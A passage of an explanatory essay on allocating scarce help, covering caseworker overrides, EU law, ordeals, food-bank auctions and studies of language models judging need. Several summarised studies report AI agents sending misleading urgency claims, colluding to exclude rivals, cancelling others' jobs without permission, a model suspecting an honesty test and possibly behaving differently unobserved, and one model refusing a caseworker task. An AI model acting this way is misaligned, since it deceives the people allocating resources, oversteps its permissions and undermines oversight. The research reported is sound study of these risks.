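An override improves decisions only if the person using it knows something the formula doesn't. The best evidence on allocating scarce help comes from *Discretionary Trees* (2024), in which Gaurab Pokharel, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler studied how caseworkers assigned homeless households to services before formal scoring. Simple rules predicted many of the decisions, and the researchers treated the rest as discretionary. Households given more intensive help as an exception benefited more from it than households chosen at random would have. Those given less help as an exception didn't have a corresponding loss. These estimates come from past records rather than an experiment, but they suggest that the caseworkers used their discretion well.

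A software fault gave researchers a more natural test. Allegheny County uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and for a time the program displayed some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. In a 2022 study of the same tool, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

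Elsewhere, people who used their discretion to overrule a test or an algorithm have done badly. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied firms that used a test to screen job applicants, and found that hires left sooner when their managers overruled the test more often. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who overrode an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm on those decisions, and the rest did better.

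Neither hiring nor bail is about need, so these results don't show that aged-care assessors would do equally badly. An assessor who visits Vera can smell the gas in her kitchen, which a questionnaire may miss, while one who only telephones her has less to add. Still, a professional's override doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

If a council has a fixed 500 hours of care to give out and an assessor raises Vera from 5 hours to 12, somebody else loses 7. That person never met the assessor and won't know what happened. Appeals have the same effect, and they favour people with persistent relatives. The council could hold back 25 hours for corrections so that it doesn't have to take them from people who already have an award. It should also let assessors lower an award as well as raise it, and require a written reason for each change.

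The council can use those reasons to improve its formula. If 60 of the year's 100 overrides mention dementia, the council has good evidence that the formula misjudges dementia, and should change it for everyone, including people whose assessors didn't override it. The council can also check whether overrides favour one group, and compare how people with and without overrides fare a few months later. Australia gave up this information when it told assessors to accept the algorithm's result.

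### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw them. Systems that rank emergency calls or sort patients in emergency care are also high-risk under the Act.

The makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and test accuracy. They must also design each system so that the person overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output. Public bodies must assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and a person seriously harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. A European version of the Australian tool would have trouble meeting the oversight rule if its assessors had to accept every result.

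These duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. A ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It would stop a housing office from marking applicants down for unrelated behaviour, such as what they post online.

The Act may also fail to cover some of the systems most like those in this history. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A points table like Australia's urgency score probably wouldn't count as AI, but a model that learned its weights from data could, even if Vera would be denied the same care under both.

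European data protection law fills part of the gap, because it applies whether or not a program counts as AI. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions made by a computer alone that seriously affect someone, though national laws can permit them with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. An agency would have to tell Vera which facts about her it had used and how they had affected the result.

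## Exaggerated claims and the division of what is left

Applicants who know which facts an allocator counts can claim those facts, whether or not they are true. As long as needs come before wants, each applicant gains by describing a want as a need, and an AI assistant can write the description.

Household E's back aches after work, and warm water helps. An assistant that has read the allocator's criteria can turn this into a page about chronic pain, hydrotherapy and the risk of losing a job, without telling an outright lie. If a tired official or a language model believes it, E's 15 kWh counts as a need. Needs could then total 37 kWh on a day when the battery holds 30, and proportional shares would stop A's oxygen concentrator after about 19 and a half hours. E risks nothing by trying. If the other households expect E to exaggerate, they have reason to do the same, and those that describe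 their requests accurately may end up with the least.

### When prices find the people in need

Bids are harder to fake than letters because a bidder has to pay, but rich people can pay more. In the 1977 paper *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...*, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when that advantage makes equal rations the better choice.

In his model, each person's ideal share is the average share plus or minus an amount that reflects their need. Equal rations miss the ideal because needs differ. A market misses it because incomes differ, so at any level of need the rich buy more. Weitzman scores each method by the average of the squared gaps between what people get and what they should get. The advantage of prices is then

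*variance of need − variance in purchases caused by income*

Suppose two towns each have four households sharing 40 bags of fuel, so an equal ration is 10 bags per household. In the first town, need raises or lowers a household's ideal share by 4 bags, and income raises or lowers its purchases by 2. In the second town, income has the same effect, but need changes the ideal share by only 1 bag.

| Household | First town: ideal / market | Second town: ideal / market |
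|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 14 / 16 | 11 / 13 |
| Poor, high need | 14 / 12 | 11 / 9 |
| Rich, low need | 6 / 8 | 9 / 11 |
| Poor, low need | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 |

In the first town, the market leaves every household 2 bags from its ideal and equal rations leave it 4 bags away, so prices do better. In the second, rations miss by only 1 bag, while the market gives more fuel to the rich household with low need than to the poor one with high need. Prices therefore work best when needs vary a lot and incomes don't. A government could test this with sales data, using Weitzman's formula: prices do better than rations if more than half of the variance in what people buy remains among people with the same income.

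The result helps the battery's allocator less than it seems to, because Weitzman measures need by how much someone buys compared with others on the same income. He says the measure could equally represent what people want or enjoy. By that measure, E's hot tub would make E one of the neediest households in town. The formula therefore shows when prices identify the keenest buyers, which is useful for dividing extra warmth among healthy adults but not for protecting a newborn.

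Letting people sell their rations doesn't solve the problem either. *Queues, Rations and Market*, a theoretical comparison, ranks rations that people may sell as better for the poor than either rations they can't sell or queues. But as Weitzman points out, a sale can leave both sides better off without getting more of the good to those who need it. For example, B might sell the nursery's heat to pay the rent.

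### Ordeals

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, suggested a different kind of burden, which economists call an ordeal. Suppose the allocator makes everyone who claims a need wait two hours. E stays at home if an evening in the tub isn't worth two hours, while B waits because the baby's warmth is worth far more. *Strategic Sorting*, a later paper by Zeckhauser on health care, describes ordeals as a dead loss, since nobody else gains from the hours people spend waiting. When people pay a price instead, somebody receives the money.

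In *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested a mild ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages. A government programme offered about $130 a year for six years to roughly the poorest 5% of households. In half of the villages, officials drew up a list of likely households, visited them at home, and enrolled those who passed a proxy means test. In the other half, families had to travel to a registration site, up to a few kilometres away, and queue to take the same test. At worst, they lost about half a day's work.

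Most richer households did not apply. At the 5th percentile of household spending, 61% of households applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest 5%, 16% received the money where people had to apply, compared with 7% in the villages where officials made the list. Among the richer half, none of whom should have qualified, the figures were 1% and 2.5%. Alatas and colleagues estimate that the same budget would reduce the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more if people had to apply, even after subtracting what applying cost them. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports that requiring applications also cost less to administer.

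The wait itself seems to have done little to screen out richer households. According to the researchers' model, they stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, so even a small inconvenience was enough to put them off. The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site. A longer journey reduced applications from rich and poor alike and didn't improve the selection. A rich family may have a motorbike for a trip that a poor family has to make on foot. An allocator that copies the scheme should therefore keep the ordeal small and actually check whether applicants qualify.

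Even in the villages that did better, 84% of the poorest households got nothing, and many of them had never applied. The main objection to ordeals is that they can also deter people in need. Household A, which came last under first come, first served, would also be last to join a two-hour queue. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the same problem when the American government closed offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients nearby fell by 16%, while applications fell by only 10%, so the closures disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified. People with little education were among the worst affected.

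AI assistants will probably make ordeals even less useful. An assistant can fill in a forty-page form for E or wait on hold all afternoon, with almost no effort from E. The ordeals that still deter people will be physical, such as travelling and standing in line, which are hardest on people who are ill or disabled.

### Checking the claims

The larger the fine for lying, the fewer claims an allocator has to check. Suppose an evening in the tub is worth £10 to E, and anyone caught lying gets no power and pays a £40 fine. If the allocator checks one claim in five, lying gives E an 80% chance of gaining £10 and a 20% chance of losing £40, which cancel out on average. If it checks more often than that, E loses on average by lying. With a £90 fine, the break-even rate falls to one check in ten.

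Large fines and rare checks save money on inspectors, but inspectors make mistakes. Suppose 1,000 households have genuine needs, the allocator checks 200 of them, and 5% of those fail because they have lost a prescription or missed a visit. Ten households then lose power they need and also pay the fine. A bigger fine makes each mistake worse and may frighten honest people out of asking.

Checking claims can hurt many people. In 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) found that about 18,000 people lost their insurance within months and that employment didn't rise. More than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, so many of those who lost coverage had presumably failed to meet the reporting requirement rather than the work requirement.

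Some checks are much easier. The company that supplies A's oxygen concentrator has a record of it, and a thermometer in B's nursery shows whether the power is keeping the baby warm. The allocator can also offer something that meets the claimed need but is of little use to anyone without it. E should welcome a heat pad that uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour if E's back is the real reason for the request, but will turn it down if the power is for a party. According to an MIT teaching handout, *14.41 Public Economics, 2002 Section Handout #11*, Nichols and Zeckhauser's work supports giving welfare in kind for much the same reason, which is that it attracts fewer impostors.

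### How food banks bid for food

Once every need is met, the allocator only has to find out how much people want what remains compared with other things they could have, not why they want it. It could measure this by how much money they would pay, but that would introduce the bias towards the rich that Weitzman described. An artificial currency removes that bias, because everyone's budget comes from the allocator and can be spent only on what it allocates.

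Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks, has used one since 2005. Before that, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank's place depended on how many pounds of food it had already received relative to its need, regardless of the type of food. The food bank in Idaho, where farmers grow a lot of potatoes, could be offered potatoes when its turn came.

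The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped to design the replacement, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). In outline, it works like this:

1. Each food bank receives a budget of "shares", which depends largely on how many poor people live in its area.
2. Twice a day, food banks place sealed bids on truckloads of food. The highest bidder gets the load and pays its bid.
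3. Bids can be negative. A food bank that takes a load nobody wants can earn shares for it.
4. Every night, Feeding America hands the shares that food banks have spent back to all of them, using the same measure of need.

Food banks can save shares for a load they badly want. During planning, one director objected that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. Others worried that small food banks would lose to large ones with professional staff, so the designers let small food banks borrow shares, bid jointly, or have a Feeding America employee bid for them.

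In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast reports that food banks chose very different food under the new bidding system from what they had been getting. Those with good local donors could save up for what they lacked, such as cereal or pasta, while poorer ones bought larger amounts of food that drew lower bids. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Prendergast estimates that the new system raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. That estimate is based on the bids, so it reflects how food bank managers valued the food and doesn't measure the health of the people who ate it.

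The food banks' budgets depend on the number of poor people nearby, which Feeding America can look up, so they have little to gain from a persuasive letter. Exaggeration would matter again if each food bank reported its own need.

### The spare 8 kWh

On the battery's first day, A, B, C and D take 22 kWh for their needs and pay nothing for it. If nobody else wants the remaining 8 kWh, E can have them. But suppose the other households also have wants, and the allocator has given every household 40 credits. It sells these 8 kWh one at a time to the highest bidders, who pay what they bid.

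| Household | Use | kWh wanted | Bid per kWh | Gets if E bids | Gets if E waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Television | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Washing machine | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Baking | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| D | Video games | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| E | Hot tub | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Equal shares of 1.6 kWh would leave A, B and C slightly short and would be almost useless to E. Bidding works better for A and B, but E would spend 20 credits on 4 kWh, which barely warms a tub, so E is wiser to wait. The others then spend 39 credits on 7 kWh, and the last kWh stays in the battery. Feeding America returns spent shares according to need, but these households began with equal budgets, so the allocator can return 7.8 credits to each. E starts the next auction with 47.8 credits and B with 31.8, so E has a better chance of a hot bath on an evening that matters more.

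E also gets no extra credits for having an expensive taste, or for calling the tub hydrotherapy. But a household can still gain by passing off a want as a need, because it then gets the power free and keeps its credits for the auction. The credits reduce the number of claims the allocator has to check, but someone still has to check claims of need, which are met first.

### AI agents that share a computer

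Bidding takes time that a household like A may not have, so people may leave it to software. AI agents already compete for computing time, and *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied this competition. Five agents each had to rebuild a series of computer programs, but only one agent could use the test machine at a time. Each had a private deadline and a budget of credits. Before every turn, the agents placed bids, argued their cases, sent private messages if they wished, and voted on the order.

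Did the agents who bid most have the least time? For GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, the researchers compared average bids with real deadlines:

| Task | Agents close to their deadline | Agents with more time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

On the first two tasks, bids matched urgency well. On the third, an allocator that treated high bids as a sign of urgency would have ranked less urgent agents above more urgent ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents had learned to recognize when they had too little time left to finish, and stopped bidding for turns that couldn't help them. If so, their bids reflected both urgency and capacity to benefit, as triage does, and the low bids on the third task may have been sensible.

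These figures cover bids, which agents paid for in credits. Messages were free, and some were plainly misleading. Other language models, used as judges, labeled what the agents wrote. One label covers agents that demanded to go first because their deadline had already passed, although the system would shut them down whatever the order. The judges recorded this in 8% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 6% with gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model with downloadable weights) and none with Anthropic's Opus 5. By contrast, GLM-5.3 sometimes declined to request any time when it had none left. Its private reasoning raised the possibility that the situation was a test of its honesty, so it might behave differently when nothing suggests it is being observed.

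Unequal budgets mattered more for some models than others. With five equal competitors, each would win first place about 20% of the time. When one agent had 1,500 credits and the rest had 1,000, the richer agent won first place in 73% of the rounds it entered with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 34% with GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 agent won mostly early on, before it had spent the extra credits.

Equal budgets wouldn't have guaranteed equal access either, because agents made deals. GLM-5.3 agents formed alliances in 27% of rounds and Opus 5 agents in 14%, often by promising to return a favour later. In a few rounds, allies kept out a rival whose request was just as good. The GLM-5.3 alliances disappeared when the researchers stopped the agents from remembering earlier rounds. It is still unknown whether the deals helped or hurt the group as a whole. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*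 (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among agents that competed for cheap hours on graphics chips and could pay a fee for guaranteed priority. Pairs of agents sometimes moved each other forward and left a third waiting, and warning them to behave fairly often didn't stop them.

Agents don't always exaggerate, even when they could. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) gave mostly small or older models a known need for computing units. When told the maximum was 30, models that needed less asked for exactly 30 in only 23 of 512 cases, and in none once they were instructed to request only what they needed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied systems that assign people to schools or jobs from ranked lists of preferences. Under two of the rules tested, agents reported their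 true preferences much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But the agents weren't always most truthful under the rules that make honesty the best policy, so such rules may not have the expected effect on them.

The operator of a shared computer can check urgency more easily than the battery's allocator can check E's back, because it can often read a job's deadline and progress from its own records instead of asking the agent. The operator should also give credits to each user rather than each agent, or someone could start ten agents and collect ten budgets. Private messages between bidders are harder to justify, since an agent with a good reason for going first can state it where the others can respond.

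## Language models as judges of need

The operator of a shared computer can look up a job's deadline, but facts about a person's need usually come in words, from an interview, a letter or a questionnaire. A language model can read these and name the person who should come first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) warn that overstretched services may feel pressure to let a model make this choice. They call this "vibe prioritization", after "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program with little oversight. Several teams have tested language models in this role, although much of their evidence comes from models that were old or small by the end of 2026.

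### Ten pairs of households

In 2022 Amanda Kube and colleagues asked 458 people from an online job marketplace to act as housing caseworkers. As Pokharel and colleagues describe the experiment, each person saw ten pairs of households from the records of homelessness services in St Louis. Participants assigned one household in each pair to emergency shelter and the other to transitional housing, which offers a longer stay and more support. Some participants saw only facts such as income, disability and number of children. Others also saw whether each household had a low, medium or high risk of becoming homeless again within two years.

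Some people favoured the household at higher risk, and others the household at lower risk, presumably because help seemed more likely to last. This resembles the conflict between greatest need and greatest benefit, but differs because a household at low risk might have managed without the housing, in which case giving it a place does little good.

Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs of households to eight models, the newest from early 2025, and asked about each pair ten times. GPT-4 at first refused, saying it wasn't qualified. When the models saw only the household facts, they mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair, but they chose the household at higher risk in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others, much as people had. When they saw only the predictions, each model stuck to one principle. GPT-3.5 chose the household at higher risk 94% of the time, while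 the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. American homelessness services have to put the most vulnerable first, so most of these models did the opposite when they weren't told which principle to use.

### Ranking the same people twice

The researchers then tried a more realistic task, with confidential questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St Louis. To keep the answers private they ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to two small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. The method has four steps:

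1. Pick about 40% of all possible pairs of households at random.
2. Show the model both households' answers and ask which should get transitional housing.
3. Combine the results into one list. A win counts for more if the losing household usually beats others.
4. Do the whole thing again and compare the two lists.

The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The last column compares all four lists with the VI-SPDAT, the homelessness questionnaire that many American communities used.

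| Group | Two runs of Llama | Two runs of DeepSeek | Models against the VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

A young person ranked near the top of DeepSeek's first list could have been almost anywhere on its second. The models' rankings agreed no better with a medical frailty score that St Louis also used (correlations between −0.03 and 0.16).

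The VI-SPDAT questionnaire has serious faults, so disagreeing with it doesn't show that the models misjudged need. The prompt may also explain part of the disagreement, because the models had to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing without being told to put the most vulnerable first. A model that favoured households likely to do well would have ranked many vulnerable people near the bottom, and all of Llama's correlations with the VI-SPDAT were slightly negative. But the prompt doesn't justify the difference between runs. If the same model ranks the same families in two nearly unrelated orders, at least one ranking is badly wrong by any standard.

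### Going round in circles

A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separates two kinds of inconsistency. A model's answers can contradict each other within a single run, or the order it gives can change from run to run.

Suppose a model ranks Ivy, Jack, Kofi and Lena for one flat by comparing every pair. It puts Ivy above Jack, Jack above Kofi, and Kofi above Ivy. Lena loses to all three. Ivy, Jack and Kofi form a circular triad, which means that no order of the three fits all the model's answers. The coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), measures how common such circles are:

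ζ = 1 − (circular triads found ÷ largest possible number)

The largest possible number of circles among *n* people is *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even and *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if it is odd. With four people it is 2, so one circle gives a ζ of 0.5. If the model had put Ivy above Kofi, there would be no circles and ζ would be 1. If it had kept the original circle but put Lena above Ivy, Ivy, Jack and Lena would form a second circle and ζ would fall to 0.

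In the original case, Ivy, Jack and Kofi have two wins each, so who gets the flat depends on the program's tie-breaking rule. None of them would learn this from the finished list, which looks the same as one without contradictions.

A perfect ζ doesn't make a list trustworthy. If a program shuffled the four names and then answered every comparison to match, its answers within a run would never conflict, but the order would change from run to run. So the researchers also compare runs, using Kendall's τ (tau). This takes the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If two lists of our four people differ only in the order of Jack and Kofi, who are next to each other, τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

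The follow-up tested three small models on the St Louis data and on 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Each cell gives ζ, then τ:

| Group | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.90 |

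If a coin toss decided every pair, a quarter of all triads would be circular and ζ would be about 0. Qwen's ζ of 0.79 for families means that about 5% of its triads were circular. Llama had the smallest share of circular triads in every group, while Qwen had the highest agreement between runs (τ). For emergency patients, however, the three models' τ values are so close that their order means little.

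These runs agree far better than those of 2025, even though both studies used Llama 3 8B and the same St Louis groups. The change of measure can't explain this, since τ is usually lower than the correlation measure used in the earlier study. The new prompt probably helped. The researchers revised it repeatedly to get consistent answers, and it defines vulnerability and asks for a short reason. They also changed other settings, which may explain part of the improvement.

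The definition of vulnerability is itself questionable. It ranks a household as more vulnerable if it seems more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even if it receives help now. A family that would certainly sleep outdoors without help but be safe with it would therefore rank low, while a family that would probably lose its housing despite help would rank high. A model could apply this definition with perfect consistency and still give homes to the wrong people. Neither ζ nor τ would reveal this error, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other.

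Applicants also cannot always rely on the reasons a model gives. In some answers, the model named one household as the winner but gave reasons that favored the other, and the researchers used another model to work out the final decision. A refused applicant who based an appeal on such an explanation would be arguing against the wrong reasons.

Still, using the two measures takes little effort. Pokharel and colleagues suggest first comparing every pair in a small sample, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 people. A low ζ means the judgements themselves conflict, so collecting more of them won't help. If ζ is high but the runs differ, more comparisons should make the list steadier.

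### Blame, names and ten thousand dollars

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 larger models, ranging from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, in versions that differed only in the applicant's name or the cause of their hardship. In one set, the applicant has no reliable transport, has lost most of their shifts and is two months behind on the rent. They either give no reason or say they had a car accident, ignored engine trouble until the car broke down, or crashed while drink-driving. In a final version, the drink-driver has started counselling.

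When the models divided $10,000 among five such applicants, the average share was $2,000. People who had caused their own trouble got $469 less than people whose trouble came from outside. People with a stigmatised cause, such as drink-driving, got a further $691 less unless they had taken steps to change, which added $795 to their share. The rent arrears were the same in every version. People also tend to give less to those they hold responsible for their need, but Lukk didn't ask people to divide money among these applicants, so the models may be harsher or more lenient than the public. More capable models don't seem to avoid the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6 showed the pattern most strongly, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed it least.

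Names had a much smaller effect, and its direction depended on whether models rated or ranked the requests. When models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants had slightly smaller advantages. When models ranked several requests side by side, Asian applicants came slightly behind white applicants, and Black applicants did no better or worse than white applicants. An agency that tested its model with ratings and then used it for rankings could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whom the model favours.

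In the money task, when four requests were identical apart from names that suggested different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When each name came with a different story, it almost never did, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121, or about 5% of an equal share. The models may have recognised the identical requests as a test of bias, or they may have split the money equally because that is plainly the right answer when only the names differ. Either way, an audit that uses only identical requests will understate the gaps that appear with realistic ones.

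Lukk also tried naming a criterion in the prompt, using a subset of the requests. One version asked models to consider "who would benefit most from receiving the funds", as a way of naming need, and another "who is most deserving of support", as a way of naming merit. These are the results for the median model:

| Advantage | Original prompt | Need named | Merit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause over self-caused | $165 | $280 | $381 |
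| Stigmatised cause, with steps to change over without | $100 | $433 | $467 |

Blame unsurprisingly counted for more when the prompt mentioned deserving. It also counted for more when the prompt was supposed to mention need, which is worrying, although the wording of that prompt actually describes capacity to benefit. A model could reasonably expect rent money to do more lasting good for someone in counselling, but it is much harder to see why someone who ignored engine trouble would benefit less from the rent than someone who had an accident. Lukk didn't test a prompt that described the harm to prevent and told the model to ignore its cause, which would suit an allocator that hands out goods by need alone.

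### Equal shares and rare diseases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 short cases about rare diseases. Each case offered a choice between two defensible actions, each serving a different principle: helping the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choice, or being fair to others who need the same resources. When fairness was one of the options, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any other principle. When they chose fairness, it more often meant equal distribution than priority for the sickest, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models favour equal division over medical need.

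The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the cases set fairness against one of the other principles and didn't directly make models choose between equal shares and the sickest patient. The category of equal distribution also includes refusing a very expensive drug because it would take too much of a limited budget. That is close to NICE's reason for having a threshold, and it can protect other patients' needs. A direct test would offer a model one treatment and two patients, one much sicker than the other, and check whether the model gives them equal chances.

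The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models chose the action that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first drafts of all the cases, and in nearly every case that involved fairness, a committee made the decision. An allocator's designers can test for the effect by telling the model that it is advising a committee, then a nurse, and checking whether the same applicant comes first both times.

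### Four pirates and their treasure

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models agree with people about what is fair when need isn't involved. In the study, 150 people each judged ten divisions of a treasure among four pirates, and models answered the same questions. One question asks whether a pirate's share is acceptable when the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the total.

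The models gave the same answer as the matching person 55% to 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, scored 61%, below Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 at 67%. Most models were harder to satisfy than people. In one comparison, people who could see only their own share accepted 80% of shares that were at or somewhat below a fair quarter, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33%. An assistant this strict could turn down an offer that its owner would have accepted.

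Han and colleagues point out that their definitions of fairness leave out need, merit and past disadvantage, so their experiment can't show whether a model would treat A's oxygen as more important than E's hot tub. It does point to a risk in training an allocator on public opinion. When the researchers trained two small models on people's answers, the gains were uneven and came mostly from copying the most common answer. On questions that divided people, training a model this way would hide the disagreement.

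### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models in simulated workplaces where people compete for something scarce. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that acts for everybody, with a team in which each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other.

One workplace is a fully booked clinic, which urgent patients phone during the morning. To fit someone in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another time. The table shows how often both patients got suitable appointments when the facts about an urgent case arrived over several calls:

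| Model | Coordinator | One agent per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76% | 68% |

When each caller gave all the facts at once, the gap shrank to four percentage points or less for Sonnet 5 and both GPT models. It stayed at 10 to 12 points for the other two. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 failed when facts were scattered, at least one agent had learned everything relevant by the end, so missing information was usually not the problem. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

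Written instructions made a large difference. The researchers told every agent not to send urgent patients away with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on facts from another caller, such as a relative, and to make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success rose from 71% to 95% for teams of Opus 5 agents and from 65% to 92% for teams of Sonnet 5 agents. Both beat their coordinators, which scored 84% and 74% without these instructions. Opus 5's agents usually had the facts already, so they seem to have lacked a rule for what urgency entitled a patient to. Sonnet 5's agents lacked information more often. When facts were scattered, one agent held all of them at some point for only 47% of the patients the team failed.

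In another simulation, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved only 30%. Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, which Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped, and teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator.

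Agents that are too alike can also waste a resource they don't need to compete for. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could send jobs to either of two resources. With one model, groups commonly sent every job to the same resource and completed six jobs when eight were possible. When each agent saw a different number, nine of 24 groups completed all eight.

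For the five households, this evidence favours one agent that hears from everybody over five assistants that bargain. The single agent can compare A's oxygen with E's hot tub, and A won't lose power just because A's assistant failed to mention the oxygen. But if the single agent penalises A for smoking, no other agent can object.

### Whether people accept the decision

People may accept an algorithm more readily in principle than when they see what it decides. *Ruled by robots* (Luhan, 2024) reports an experiment on redistributing income, conducted with Marina Chugunova, in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Yet participants rated human decisions more highly. According to the University of Portsmouth's summary of the research, the ratings depended mainly on participants' own material interests and ideas of fairness. Participants tolerated reasonable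 departures from their ideals but reacted strongly against decisions that fitted no established principle of fairness.

Evidence also suggests that people consider AI more impartial than humans but still want a human to allocate scarce goods, unless they are reminded of human bias. These findings conflict on which decision-maker people prefer, and the answer may depend on the alternative they have in mind. For this reason, *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) uses a survey of parents to compare algorithms with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions and professional judgement as ways for schools to allocate scarce resources. A housing office that consults the public should also name the alternatives, because a tenant who prefers a model to a lottery may still prefer a caseworker to either.

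Luhan's result suggests that a model's inconsistency could damage public trust more than its being a machine. A family ranked near the top on Monday and near the bottom on Tuesday can't connect its ranking to any principle.

### Gathering facts, applying a rule and judging

An institution could give a language model any of three jobs, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

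The safest use of a language model is to gather facts. A model could talk to B, ask follow-up questions and fill in a fixed form with the newborn's age, the room's size and temperature, and whether a neighbour has a warm room to share. For each entry it should record what B said, so that B or an official can correct mistakes. The form should leave out names, and should leave out the cause of the need unless the institution has openly decided that blame counts. If the cause is left out, whatever scores the form can't penalise A for smoking. If an entry is blank, the model should ask another question. In the 2025 St Louis rankings, unanswered questions were among the features that most influenced where some households ranked, and applicants may leave a question blank for many reasons unrelated to need.

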